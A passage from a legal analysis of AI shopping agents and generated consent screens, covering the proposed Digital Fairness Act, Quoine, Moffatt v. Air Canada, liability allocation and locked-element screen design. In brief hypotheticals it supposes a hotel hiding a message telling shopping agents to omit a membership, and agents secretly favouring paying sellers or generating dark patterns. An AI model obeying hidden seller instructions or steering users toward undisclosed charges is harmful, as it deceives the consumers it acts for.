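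Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. That approach seems better for the $3,600 room, because the hotel's manager would recognise the error on seeing the booking, even though nobody was thinking about it when the agent paid.

The majority's approach is also harder to apply to a language model. B2C2's program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), so its programmer's intentions explained what it did. Nobody at a company that builds a shopping agent decides in advance which offers it will take, so a court looking for a programmer who knew of the mistake would almost never find one.

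The guest has a stronger case over the omitted membership than Quoine had over the trades, because the guest is mistaken about a term of the contract. The case would then depend heavily on what the hotel knew. If its staff had noticed that shopping agents often left the membership out of their summaries, and kept the wording because sign-ups rose, the guest could argue that the hotel was knowingly taking advantage of a mistake. The Singapore ruling doesn't bind courts in the United States, the EU or the UK, but it is the obvious starting point for lawyers there.

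### What Articles 26 and 27 would change

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would regulate the approval step directly. According to Legal 500, Article 3 defines an automated system as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including making contracts, without needing human intervention. This definition doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI. Dolejš reports that the law firm Bristows thinks it could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, such as a program that reorders printer ink. The software still meets the definition even if the user approves every purchase.

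Article 26 would apply to any trader that offers such a system to consumers, including a retailer with its own shopping assistant. The hotel's booking assistant might therefore fall under it too, if it makes contracts for guests. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three levels of autonomy:

1. The consumer confirms every contract the agent proposes.
2. The consumer confirms only some contracts, according to criteria they set, such as a maximum price.
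3. The agent makes contracts without confirmation.

The consumer could change the setting at any time, and the provider would have to offer clear and accessible controls for it. The provider would also have to confirm the choice on a durable medium, such as an email, that the consumer can keep and the provider can't later alter. That email could settle a later argument about what the guest had authorised, but not about what the hotel could reasonably believe, because the hotel never receives it.

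Whenever the consumer's setting calls for confirmation, the agent would first have to show the main pre-contractual information, including the price and the seller's identity. The summary "Room for Friday, $360" would fail because it doesn't name the hotel. Adding the name wouldn't be enough on any sensible reading, since the summary would still omit the $14.99 monthly charge that is part of the offer's price.

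The strictest rule is Article 26(4)(b). If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy. An agent that earns a commission from the hotel would have to ask before booking the room, while one funded by subscriptions could book it without asking. If OpenAI began taking a cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases, its agents might no longer be allowed to buy unattended in the EU.

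American law has no equivalent. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, finds no current requirement to disclose such conflicts and proposes that developers and deployers of consumer agents owe users a duty of loyalty. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 that would impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on companies whose agents act for users, Forkast reports. The draft would also require large platforms to work with independent agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*.

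Article 27 eases the seller's duties to provide information when both sides use automated systems. This makes sense up to a point, because large type does not help a program read a price. But the guest's agent can only summarize what the hotel sends. If the hotel were allowed to leave out the renewal price, the agent could not pass it on to the guest.

Article 26 does not cover financial services. So if the guest's agent added travel insurance to the booking, the confirmation rules would probably cover the room but not the insurance.

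The proposal would let the Commission fine companies that break these rules up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. But Article 26 puts its duties on the agent's provider, and national contract law would still largely determine whether the hotel can enforce a membership that the agent failed to mention. The proposal's preamble adds that consumers don't give up their rights by using an agent, even a fully autonomous one.

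Another part of the proposal might make the membership harmless anyway. A free trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed it when the trial ended, as Busch explains in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions. The hotel's membership would then lapse after 30 days unless the guest chose to continue. Busch approves of the rule but points out that a seller could avoid it by charging one euro for the trial. It is also unclear whether a fully autonomous agent could give the confirmation itself, which would undermine the rule's purpose.

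### Two model texts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template that countries can enact. It covers contracts in general, including those between businesses. Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid just because an automated system formed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't prevent this attribution.

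Under Article 8 of the model law, the other side can't rely on an automated act if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. For the $3,600 room, this rule is much closer to Lord Mance's approach than to the majority's in *Quoine*. It would also cover the omitted membership, at least if the hotel had reason to think agents were leaving it out.

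In May 2025, the European Law Institute (ELI), a body of lawyers that drafts proposals for European law, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. According to Busch, the rules set requirements for an agent's design and give the consumer contractual rights afterwards. Article 12 requires the agent's provider to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

The UNCITRAL text therefore deals mainly with whether the hotel and the guest have a contract, while the ELI rules focus more on the company that built the agent. The Digital Fairness Act follows the ELI rules in this and also requires an agent with a conflict of interest to ask for confirmation. Neither model text is binding by itself. The Commission has asked a group of experts to draft model contract terms for AI contracting, which will draw on the UNCITRAL text.

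### Busch's case for new rules

Busch has argued for rules on shopping agents since before the Commission made its proposal. In his view, EU consumer law assumes a human buyer who looks at a screen. When an agent orders through a protocol, the seller can't comply with a rule about the words on a button, because there is no button. He wants the law to keep the purposes of such rules and find new ways to achieve them. For example, a seller might have to provide a withdrawal function that software can call, alongside the withdrawal button for people.

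Busch's earlier proposals were more detailed. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) lists standard interfaces for purchases and cancellations, confirmation signals that keep the consumer in control, a way for people to override the agent, and logs of the agent's reasons. In the 2026 paper, Busch suggests stronger design rules where no human checks the purchase, and compulsory "circuit-breakers" that bring the human back in for purchases above a certain value or of certain products.

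He also thinks that waiting would be harmful. Without clear rules, cautious companies might not offer agents in the EU, while less cautious ones would offer them with weaker protection. He compares this to online platforms, which the EU regulated only once they were large and hard to change.

The obvious objection is that it's too early to write rules for agents. Busch cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that agents could handle 10 to 20 percent of online purchases in 2030, but nobody knows which kinds will succeed, and a rule written for today's agents could fit later ones badly. He partly agrees, preferring gradual reform and leaving detailed rules for protocols until it is clearer which standards will last. Three levels of autonomy seem general enough to still apply if the technology changes. A definition that also covers the printer-ink program seems too broad, since the program's owner might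 have to make a formal choice about a machine that only buys ink.

Apple, Google and TikTok also argued in the public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act that the EU already has enough law, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They made this argument about the Act as a whole, and it is reasonable for fake countdown timers, which existing law already covers. It is weaker for agents, because a European lawyer can't currently tell a hotel with confidence whether an agent's order satisfies the button rule.

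Sibony and colleagues are more reserved, leaving open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they use AI agents. Dolejš reports that Busch calls Articles 26 and 27 the most innovative part of the proposal and says the disclosure duty should stop agents from becoming "double agents". Busch is hardly a neutral judge of these articles, however, since the Commission's impact assessment cites his work.

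### Whether people read approval requests

The most serious doubt about Article 26 is whether its heavy reliance on confirmation will work in practice, because people who constantly have to confirm things stop reading them. Domínguez de Olazábal makes this objection to the proposal's controls for addictive features. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, with companies overwhelming people with settings and choices and then blaming the law for the irritation. The same could happen with a shopping agent that asks the user to approve every tube of toothpaste.

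There is good evidence that people seldom read terms even once. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. A short summary is much easier to read than a licence, so this figure probably exaggerates the problem for agents' requests. But people often ignore shorter requests too. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list of permissions that Android phones then displayed before an app was installed.

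*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking over five days and found that people paid less attention to warnings as the warnings were repeated. In a separate three-week field experiment, people also became less likely to heed warnings about app permissions. Both effects were weaker when the warnings changed their appearance.

That finding complicates the design of approval screens. An AI can easily vary the look of each request, which might keep the user attentive, but moving the buttons would make slips more likely. Changing the colour or heading while leaving the buttons in place would be a reasonable compromise, though none of these experiments involved purchases.

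The closest evidence on agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching works for a programmer who can see the agent's work and undo it, but a guest can't watch a booking in the same way and may first notice the membership when a charge appears a month later.

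A guest who carefully reads "Room for Friday, $360" three times still won't find out about the membership, because the summary doesn't mention it. Confirmation protects people from an agent that proposes the wrong thing but describes it accurately, and does very little if the description is wrong.

This makes the middle level of autonomy the most promising of the three, if the guest chooses good criteria. Suppose they make 40 purchases a month through the agent and tell it to ask for approval only when a purchase is above $100 or renews. They might see three requests instead of 40, and have more reason to read them. If they instead set only a price limit of $400, the $360 offer would go through without a request, while the rule on renewals should catch it. But that rule works only if the agent recognises that the membership renews, and a model that left the membership out of the summary may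 well miss it here too.

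## Deciding who is answerable

A hotel guest who finds an unexpected $14.99 membership charge on a card statement may have four companies to blame, and each can blame the other three. The hotel sold the membership. The guest's shopping agent, if there was one, left it out of the summary. A model developer trained the AI that wrote the offer, and an interface vendor supplied the chat window that showed the terms in small grey type.

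### Five questions

No statute contains a single test for dividing the blame, but courts and regulators tend to rely on the same few facts. Five questions bring them out:

1. Who chose the goal? The answer is usually in the instructions to the AI and in whatever the business rewarded, such as sign-ups.
2. Who could have limited the screen, for instance by fixing the wording of the price or the size of the type?
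3. Who gained from the click?
4. Who knew of the defect, or had the evidence and didn't look?
5. Who can repair the harm?

The answers affect different things, so they don't add up to a score. The goal and the missing limits help show who caused the defect. Gain helps show who should pay money back, and knowledge mostly affects penalties. Whoever can repair the harm should do so at once, even while the companies are still arguing about the rest.

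Suppose the hotel told its assistant to increase membership sign-ups, and the vendor's chat window shows secondary text in small grey type unless the hotel changes the setting. Some guests book in the hotel's chat, while others use a shopping agent.

| | Hotel | Provider of the shopping agent | Model developer | Interface vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the goal? | Yes, more sign-ups | Only for its own summary | No, it trained a general model | No, but it chose the default style |
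| Could have limited the screen? | Yes, by fixing the price line and the style | Yes, for its own summary | Only through general safeguards | Yes, for type and colour |
| Gained from the click? | $14.99 a month | Perhaps a commission | A usage fee, whether or not the guest joins | A licence fee, unless it takes a share of sales |
| Knew of the defect? | Yes, once it tests or gets complaints | Yes, once users complain | Probably not | Only if someone reports it |
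| Can repair the harm? | Yes, it holds the money | It can correct the summary and pay for losses | It can improve the model | It can change the style |

The hotel has the worst answers overall. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) divides responsibility in a similar way. The developer answers for the product's design, its defects and the limits it promised. The deployer answers for the task it set, the access it gave the agent and whether anyone was watching the agent.

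### The excuse that the software did it

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that nobody could apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused.

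In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A hotel whose assistant wrote "the membership is free" would therefore gain little by pointing to a page with the correct price.

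The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't make Air Canada liable for every mistake its chatbot might make. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation and won because the airline had not taken reasonable care. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't show how much testing would have been enough. The conversation took place before ChatGPT launched, and the chatbot may have followed a script.

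*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 9 March 2026, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It advises them to test an agent before using it, have people check its work regularly, and fix problems quickly, especially if it deals with many customers or with vulnerable ones. If a supplier provides the agent, the business should check that the supplier has trained it to comply. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but the consumer law it explains is.

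California brought a case against the clothing retailer Todd Snyder over a faulty consent screen. For 40 days in late 2023, visitors who clicked a link to set their cookie preferences saw a banner that vanished at once, so they couldn't opt out. The same fault stopped the website from processing automatic opt-out signals from browsers. According to Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025), the order found that the company "would have known" if it had monitored its website. Instead it relied on other companies' privacy tools "without knowing their limitations or validating their operation".

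The retailer agreed to a fine of $345,178, which the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted in May 2025. Hunton's *California Privacy Protection Agency Fines Retailer $345,000* reports that the fine also covered other conduct, such as asking people for a photograph of themselves holding an identity document. Baker McKenzie's *Retailer fined for cookie consent misconfigurations and excessive opt-out hurdles* lists the failure to monitor the consent tool as a separate violation. AdExchanger's *Regulators Want Privacy In Practice, Not Just On Paper* quotes the agency's head of enforcement, Michael Macko, as saying that using such a tool "doesn't get you off the hook for compliance".

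A banner that vanishes every time is easy to find, because one click reveals the fault. But if an AI composes the banner and leaves out the refusal button for one visitor in 200, a manager who clicks through it a dozen times will probably see nothing wrong. The duty to monitor is therefore more demanding for generated screens.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does so, nobody would ask "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He objected to descriptions of agents that "break loose" with wills of their own. According to Hennis, he also claimed that when companies described systems acting beyond human control, reviewers of the audit trails later found that the systems had been carrying out somebody's instructions.

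Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, thinks this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. That probably goes too far, because a conference remark isn't binding, and Ferguson made his after a series of security incidents and wasn't discussing checkout pages. The logs are still worth keeping, because a screen record proves only what the guest saw, not who asked the AI to raise sign-ups.

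The CMA's comparison with employees covers more cases than Ferguson's comparison with tools. If the hotel asks for more sign-ups and the assistant gets them by showing the price in small type, both comparisons make the hotel responsible. But if the hotel told the assistant to show every price in large type and it didn't, Ferguson's remark doesn't settle who is responsible. An employer, by contrast, is often liable for a worker who disobeys instructions while doing the job.

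### Making a tool and using one

The same Andrew Ferguson has argued against holding toolmakers liable for what their customers do. He dissented in 2024 when the FTC banned Rytr, which makes an AI writing assistant, from offering any service for generating customer reviews. The agency had found that some Rytr users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the FTC withdrew the ban on 22 December 2025.

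The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* notes that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of one. It quotes Ferguson's objection that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and typewriters. It also repeats that people who use AI to break the law should be held accountable. It suggests a distinction between making a general tool, which is usually lawful, and using that tool to deceive someone.

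The line has exceptions. According to the order, a supplier may be liable for a customer's deception in at least three situations:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material, which a seller then uses on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law.

A model developer whose system writes poems, computer code and hotel offers is not answerable under this test, at least until it has reason to know that a particular customer is using the system to deceive people. The interface vendor's position depends more on what it sells. A chat window with an adjustable text style is a general tool, but a ready-made "high-conversion" checkout that hides the renewal price looks more like deceptive marketing material. If the vendor also runs the hotel's tests and sees that most guests don't know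 about the $14.99, it has reason to know how the hotel is using its product.

The provider of the shopping agent can't rely on the line in the same way, because it uses its tool on consumers itself. According to Ashurst's *Free agent?*, the safeguards that the CMA suggests for such an agent include accepting liability for its actions, requiring the user's confirmation for high-risk ones, and keeping audit logs. In the United States, a company may commit deception under the FTC's proposed policy statement if it intentionally designs its AI to pursue undisclosed objectives that users wouldn't expect, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. The proposal is mainly about ideological bias, but its reasoning would also fit an agent that secretly favours hotels that pay its provider.

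The Rytr order is a fairly weak precedent. Rytr consented to the withdrawal, so no court examined the reasoning, and the FTC acted under a White House plan to reconsider orders that burden AI. A later commission could decide differently. For now, Holland & Knight (2026) find that the agency still pursues concrete misrepresentations but won't broadly restrict a tool just because someone could misuse it.

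American politicians are also reconsidering how much model developers should answer for. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI's creators should be liable for what they build. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the law doesn't clearly settle whether the model's developer or the business using it is at fault. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Reuters (2026), in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, reports that the FTC has also opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs over possible dangers to consumers.

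For products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, Europe's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable without proof of fault. But Hennis explains that it covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. An unwanted hotel membership is none of these, so the guest would need another claim.

### What the business loses

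When a business used a misleading screen to get a guest's click, the guest may be able to get out of part or all of the deal. If the arbitration clause is unenforceable because the guest never had adequate notice of it, the hotel has to defend itself in court, possibly against a class action. If the membership agreement is unenforceable, the hotel has no right to the monthly fee. The room booking usually remains binding in the United States, but in the EU a badly labelled order button can release the guest from paying for the room too.

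Data sharing based on invalid consent is harder to undo. Under the GDPR, the hotel has to stop sharing the travel history, delete what it had no right to process and generally tell the partners that received it. But these steps can't undo what an airline's marketing staff have already learned from the information, and a data broker may already have sold it.

The hotel may also owe refunds. A guest who paid three monthly charges can ask for $44.97, and one who paid eleven can ask for $164.89. The FTC can seek refunds for everyone affected by a breach of ROSCA, the federal law on negative options, as it did with Amazon. Refunds are harder for the agency to obtain when a practice breaks only the general ban on deception, because since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) it usually has to win an administrative case before suing for the money. In the UK, the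 CMA warns in its guidance that a business may have to compensate affected consumers.

Fines come on top of refunds. The CMA can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and can do so without going to court. Breaches of the UK's version of the GDPR carry a separate maximum fine of £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would cap fines at 6 percent of worldwide turnover only when the European Commission imposes them. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, in cases that national authorities coordinate, each country's maximum fine would have to remain at least 4 percent of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if the turnover cannot be established.

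A hotel group with a worldwide turnover of €50 million, €20 million of it from the EU countries concerned, could be fined up to the equivalent of €5 million under UK consumer law and up to €3 million by the Commission under the proposal. The maximum national fine would have to be at least €800,000. A hotel that found the problem itself and refunded its guests could reasonably expect to pay far less than these maximums.

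### When knowledge matters

Many of these claims don't depend on what anyone at the hotel knew or intended. The table gives the general position.

| Claim or penalty | Does knowledge or intent matter? |
|---|---|
| American guest argues that they never accepted the terms | No |
| EU guest relies on a badly labelled order button | No |
| American guest cancels over a material false statement | No |
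| Guest claims damages for negligent misrepresentation | Carelessness is enough |
| Guest claims damages for fraud | Yes; the hotel knew the statement was false or didn't care |
| FTC seeks refunds under ROSCA | No |
| FTC seeks civil penalties under ROSCA | Yes, though a court can infer knowledge from the circumstances |
| EU regulator imposes a fine under the GDPR | Intent or negligence |
| California seeks its higher privacy penalty for adults' data | Yes; the maximum is three times as high for an intentional violation |
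| FTC pursues a toolmaker for a customer's deception | Often; reason to know can be enough |

The GDPR entry comes from *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice held that a company can be negligent without realising it was breaking the law, as long as it couldn't have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. The court held on the same day that a regulator can generally fine an organisation for what a supplier does with personal data on its behalf.

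A deployer often learns from its own tests that users misunderstand a screen. In the earlier invented test of two booking screens, 240 of every 1,000 guests who saw the vague screen accepted without knowing about the monthly charge. Suppose the hotel shows that screen to 10,000 guests a month from January to April, and a manager receives the test results on 1 March. About 2,400 guests a month join without knowing about the charge, or 9,600 in all. The hotel may owe refunds to all of them, but it will have particular trouble defending its charges to the 4,800 who joined after 1 March, because it could no longer plead a mistake once it knew about the problem and chose to continue.

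Complaints can have the same effect. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. If the same answer had misled another passenger a month later, Air Canada could hardly have claimed not to know about the problem.

This slightly rewards a hotel that never tests anything, since it has no damaging report to hand over. But the hotel would still owe refunds, and the Todd Snyder order held the retailer responsible for faults it would have found by looking. The CMA treats testing and monitoring as part of what a business should do, so having no results is itself a bad sign. If a lawyer commissions the test, legal privilege in the United States can protect the lawyer's advice, but it generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as how many guests understood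 the price.

It is less clear who is answerable when no person knows what the software has found. A model that adjusts screens might record in its working notes that smaller type raises sign-ups, without anyone at the hotel reading them. In *Quoine*, the Singapore case about automated trades, the majority considered the knowledge of a human programmer, not the program. But the notes are on the hotel's servers, and a regulator could argue that the hotel had reason to read them, particularly once complaints started arriving.

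### Contracts between the companies

The hotel will probably try to pass some of this risk to its suppliers, usually through an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. For example, the interface vendor might promise to pay for any claim caused by a fault in its chat window.

An indemnity changes who ultimately pays, but not what the hotel owes the guest, who never signed it. The hotel has to refund the guest first and then claim the money from the vendor. The hotel bears the risk that the vendor disputes the claim or goes bankrupt. This is consistent with the CMA's guidance that a business remains responsible for an agent that someone else built.

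Most indemnities also have limits. Suppose the hotel refunds one monthly charge to each of the 9,600 guests, a total of $143,904. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's licence fees of $60,000, the hotel still pays $83,904, plus the cost of finding the guests and answering the regulator.

Fines are even harder to pass on. English courts are reluctant to let a company that is fined for its own wrongdoing recover the money from someone else, and some insurance policies exclude fines. A vendor will also usually refuse to cover losses caused by the hotel's own instructions. If the log shows that the hotel asked for more sign-ups and ignored the vendor's warning about grey text, the indemnity may be worthless.

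Model developers often sell access on standard terms that disclaim the accuracy of the output and make the customer responsible for checking it. A small hotel can't negotiate these terms and often has no contract with the developer because it bought the assistant from a reseller. It may then owe the guest a refund with no realistic way to recover the money from anyone.

### Is this fair to the deployer?

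The case against holding the hotel responsible for everything its AI writes is that people are usually to blame only for what they chose or could have foreseen. Even after thousands of tests, a language model can produce a sentence that nobody at the hotel wrote, saw or expected. Making the hotel pay for that sentence treats a careful business like a careless one. Businesses may also return to rigid templates, in which case guests would lose explanations in their own language or in larger type.

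A hotel that lets an AI compose its booking screen has chosen to let the screen vary. It could have shown every guest the same tested page, but it expected to gain from using the AI. The guest had no say in that choice and usually can't tell that an AI wrote the offer. If one of them has to bear the loss from an unpredictable screen, it should be the hotel, which can also spread that loss over all its bookings.

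Strict responsibility for refunds is expensive mainly for businesses that could have foreseen the problem. If one screen in 1,000 is defective, at most ten guests among 10,000 a month will join because of a bad one. Refunding three charges to each costs $449.70, which a hotel can treat as an ordinary business expense. If 240 guests in every 1,000 join without knowing the price, the same refunds cost $107,928 a month, but a small test would have found a defect that common.

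The reply is less convincing when the hotel faces punishment. A refund only returns the $44.97 that the hotel should never have taken, but a fine of several million euros is a penalty, and it's hard to justify if the hotel tested carefully and fixed the fault within a day. Existing law partly reflects this difference, since ROSCA requires knowledge for civil penalties but not for refunds.

The reply also fits some deployers badly. A family hotel that buys a finished assistant may have no setting that fixes the price line, and the developer may replace the underlying model without telling anyone. The hotel chose the product, but it didn't meaningfully choose that variation. It should still refund its guests, because it has their money. Strengthening the hotel's claim against its supplier would be a better remedy for the unfairness than weakening the guest's claim against the hotel.

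### Dividing the hotel's losses

Given the facts in the table of four companies, the hotel is answerable to guests who booked in its own chat. It set the goal, could have changed the grey text and received the fees. It should refund the memberships, stop sharing the travel histories and withdraw the screen. The interface vendor supplied a poor default, but the hotel could have changed it. The model developer probably owes these guests nothing.

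The result changes with the facts. These are predictions, and the final cost would depend on the contracts.

| Change in the facts | Who answers to the guest? | Who should bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel specified large black type, and the vendor's software ignored it | The hotel | Mostly the vendor |
| The vendor sold a layout designed to hide renewal prices | The hotel, and perhaps the vendor | Both, if the hotel knew what it was buying |
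| The developer changed the model without notice, and the hotel caught the fault in two days | The hotel, for refunds | The hotel, unless its contract required notice of changes |
| The hotel stated the price clearly, but the guest's agent left it out | The agent's provider; the hotel may also be unable to enforce the membership | Mostly the agent's provider |
| The hotel hid a message telling agents not to mention the membership | The hotel | The hotel, with a strong case for penalties |
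| The hotel read its test results and kept the vague screen | The hotel | The hotel, with a strong case for penalties |

A guest can ask for the money back without working any of this out first. The sensible first step is to write to the company that charged the card, here the hotel, and to copy in the agent's provider if an agent made the booking. If the hotel blames its software supplier, the guest can reply that the hotel can take that up with the supplier.

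## Building a generated consent screen that meets the tests

The hotel could have avoided most of those losses by keeping the AI away from the parts of the screen that determine whether consent is valid. People can write the agreement wording and the buttons in advance, ordinary software can fill in the figures, and the AI can still explain the offer in a separate part of the screen.

### The construction steps

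The hotel starts by listing every decision the guest makes on the screen. "Book for $360?" combined four decisions: the room, the booking terms with their arbitration clause, the membership and the sharing of travel history. Each needs its own control or screen, so that a guest can book a room without joining or sharing anything. This adds taps, and the hotel will lose some sign-ups, since some guests joined only because they hadn't noticed.

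The second step is to take the facts from the transaction data: the price, the company that gets the money, the renewal price and date, and the name of every company that will receive personal data. The model should never write these itself. A2UI, the standard for building screens from approved components, helps because it keeps the values on a screen in a data model separate from the components that display them, as Google Cloud explains. But the agent sends both, so the hotel's own software still has to fill in the values from its records. Getting those records in order is most of the work. The booking system will have the room price, but the renewal date may be in a billing system, and the list of data partners in a contract signed by the marketing department.

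Third, the hotel writes the legally required words and makes them locked elements, which the AI may not write, change, move or hide. The locked elements should include the renewal terms, tick boxes, button labels, the sentence that names the button, and their order. They also need a reserved block with fixed type and colours, because a bright banner from the AI could draw attention away from a notice without changing its wording. The AI's text goes in a separate box that can't contain buttons or use larger type.

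Instructing the model not to use dark patterns would be easier than locking elements, but the best prompt that Chen and colleagues tested still left dark patterns in more than a third of components. The drawbacks of locking are that a lawyer has to approve the wording for each country and language, and that a mistake in a locked element reaches every guest.

The AI then writes only explanation. It can say why a room fits the request, or restate the renewal terms in simpler words. When it needs a figure, it can write a placeholder such as "monthly price", which software replaces with $14.99. It should also stick to the facts the hotel supplies. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80 percent of the people surveyed reported understanding the trials better,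 but the model made errors when it went beyond the source text. The drawback is that the assistant will sometimes have to answer "I don't know" to a reasonable question.

Next, software checks the finished display before the guest can press anything. Useful rules include:

- Every required fact is present and matches the transaction data.
- The notice names the button exactly as its label reads.
- Every tick box is empty.
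- The notice and the button are visible together on this guest's device.
- The buttons for accepting and refusing are the same size.
- The text has a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum for normal type. A common pale grey on white has about 2.8 to 1.
- The AI's text contains no figures of its own, and doesn't use "free" without an end date.

The checks have to run after the guest's device has drawn the page, which causes a short delay, and they will reject some harmless screens. They also can't judge meaning, so "Most guests find that the membership pays for itself" would pass every rule above even if it were false. A second AI model could look for claims like this, but it will make mistakes too, so the hotel should let it reject screens but not approve any that failed a check.

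If a check fails, the guest sees a fixed screen that people wrote and tested earlier. If the model instead revised its screen until it passed, the final version might still have faults that the rules can't detect. Repairing one fault may also leave another, since more than half of the faulty components in Chen and colleagues' main study had at least two deceptive designs.

The hotel has to maintain the fixed screen in every language it offers, and some guests will miss a useful explanation. If 3 percent of 10,000 generated screens fail in a month, 300 guests see the plainer fixed screen, which seems a small drawback. The hotel can also show the fixed screen when the model is slow. If the fixed screen fails as well, the hotel shouldn't take the order. The hotel saves a screen record of whichever version the guest sees.

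### Three designs compared

The steps above produce a screen made of approved components with locked elements. The hotel could instead use only the fixed screen or let the AI generate the whole page.

| | Full generation | Approved components with locked elements | Fixed screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal risk | Highest; any word, button or position may be wrong for one guest | Lower, and mostly in the AI's explanation | Lowest after testing, but a mistake affects everyone |
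| Clarity | Ranges from excellent to misleading | Consistent facts, with an explanation that can fit the guest | Consistent, but some guests may need more help |
| Accessibility | Can adapt to the guest, but nobody has tested that exact page | The hotel can test each component in advance, then check combinations | The hotel can test it thoroughly, but it adapts little |
| Effort | Little design work and a great deal of checking | The most work at the start | The least work, unless there are many offers or languages |

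Full generation is improving quickly. On one set of prompts, Leviathan and colleagues found output errors in 29 percent of pages generated with Gemini 2.0 Flash and in none with Gemini 3. Showing a page while the model was still writing it also cut the wait by about half. Better models will probably solve the speed problem, but they won't remove the legal one, because a page with error-free code can still put the renewal price in the wrong place.

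Approved components with locked elements seem the best choice for a hotel group that sells complicated offers in several languages. A family hotel with one membership and two kinds of room should probably use a fixed screen instead of paying for a generated one.

### Tying an approval to the facts

Payment systems already have ways to connect a person's approval to particular facts. In the EU, an online payment often requires strong customer authentication, in which the customer confirms it with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Article 5 of the EU rules, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, adds a requirement called dynamic linking:

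1. The payment provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. It generates a code that is specific to both.
3. It accepts the code only for that amount and that payee. Any change to either makes the code invalid.

If a guest approves a $360 payment to the hotel and a criminal changes it to $3,600, the approval no longer works. The UK has the same rule. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the EU rule doesn't prescribe a technical method, so banks can generate the authentication code in different ways.

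Dynamic linking is meant to prevent fraud, according to the preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). It is good evidence that somebody with the guest's phone and fingerprint approved a $360 payment to this hotel. But it covers only the amount and the payee, so the guest's approval would look the same whether or not a membership came with the room.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can cover more, because the user approves a whole checkout. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The agent assembles the purchase details but must pass them to a "trusted surface", a separate display that obtains the user's consent and then their signature. This display must not use a language model. Each party must also check the signed approvals with deterministic code. Much as with locked elements, the reasoning is that software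 that can be wrong in unpredictable ways shouldn't control the final question.

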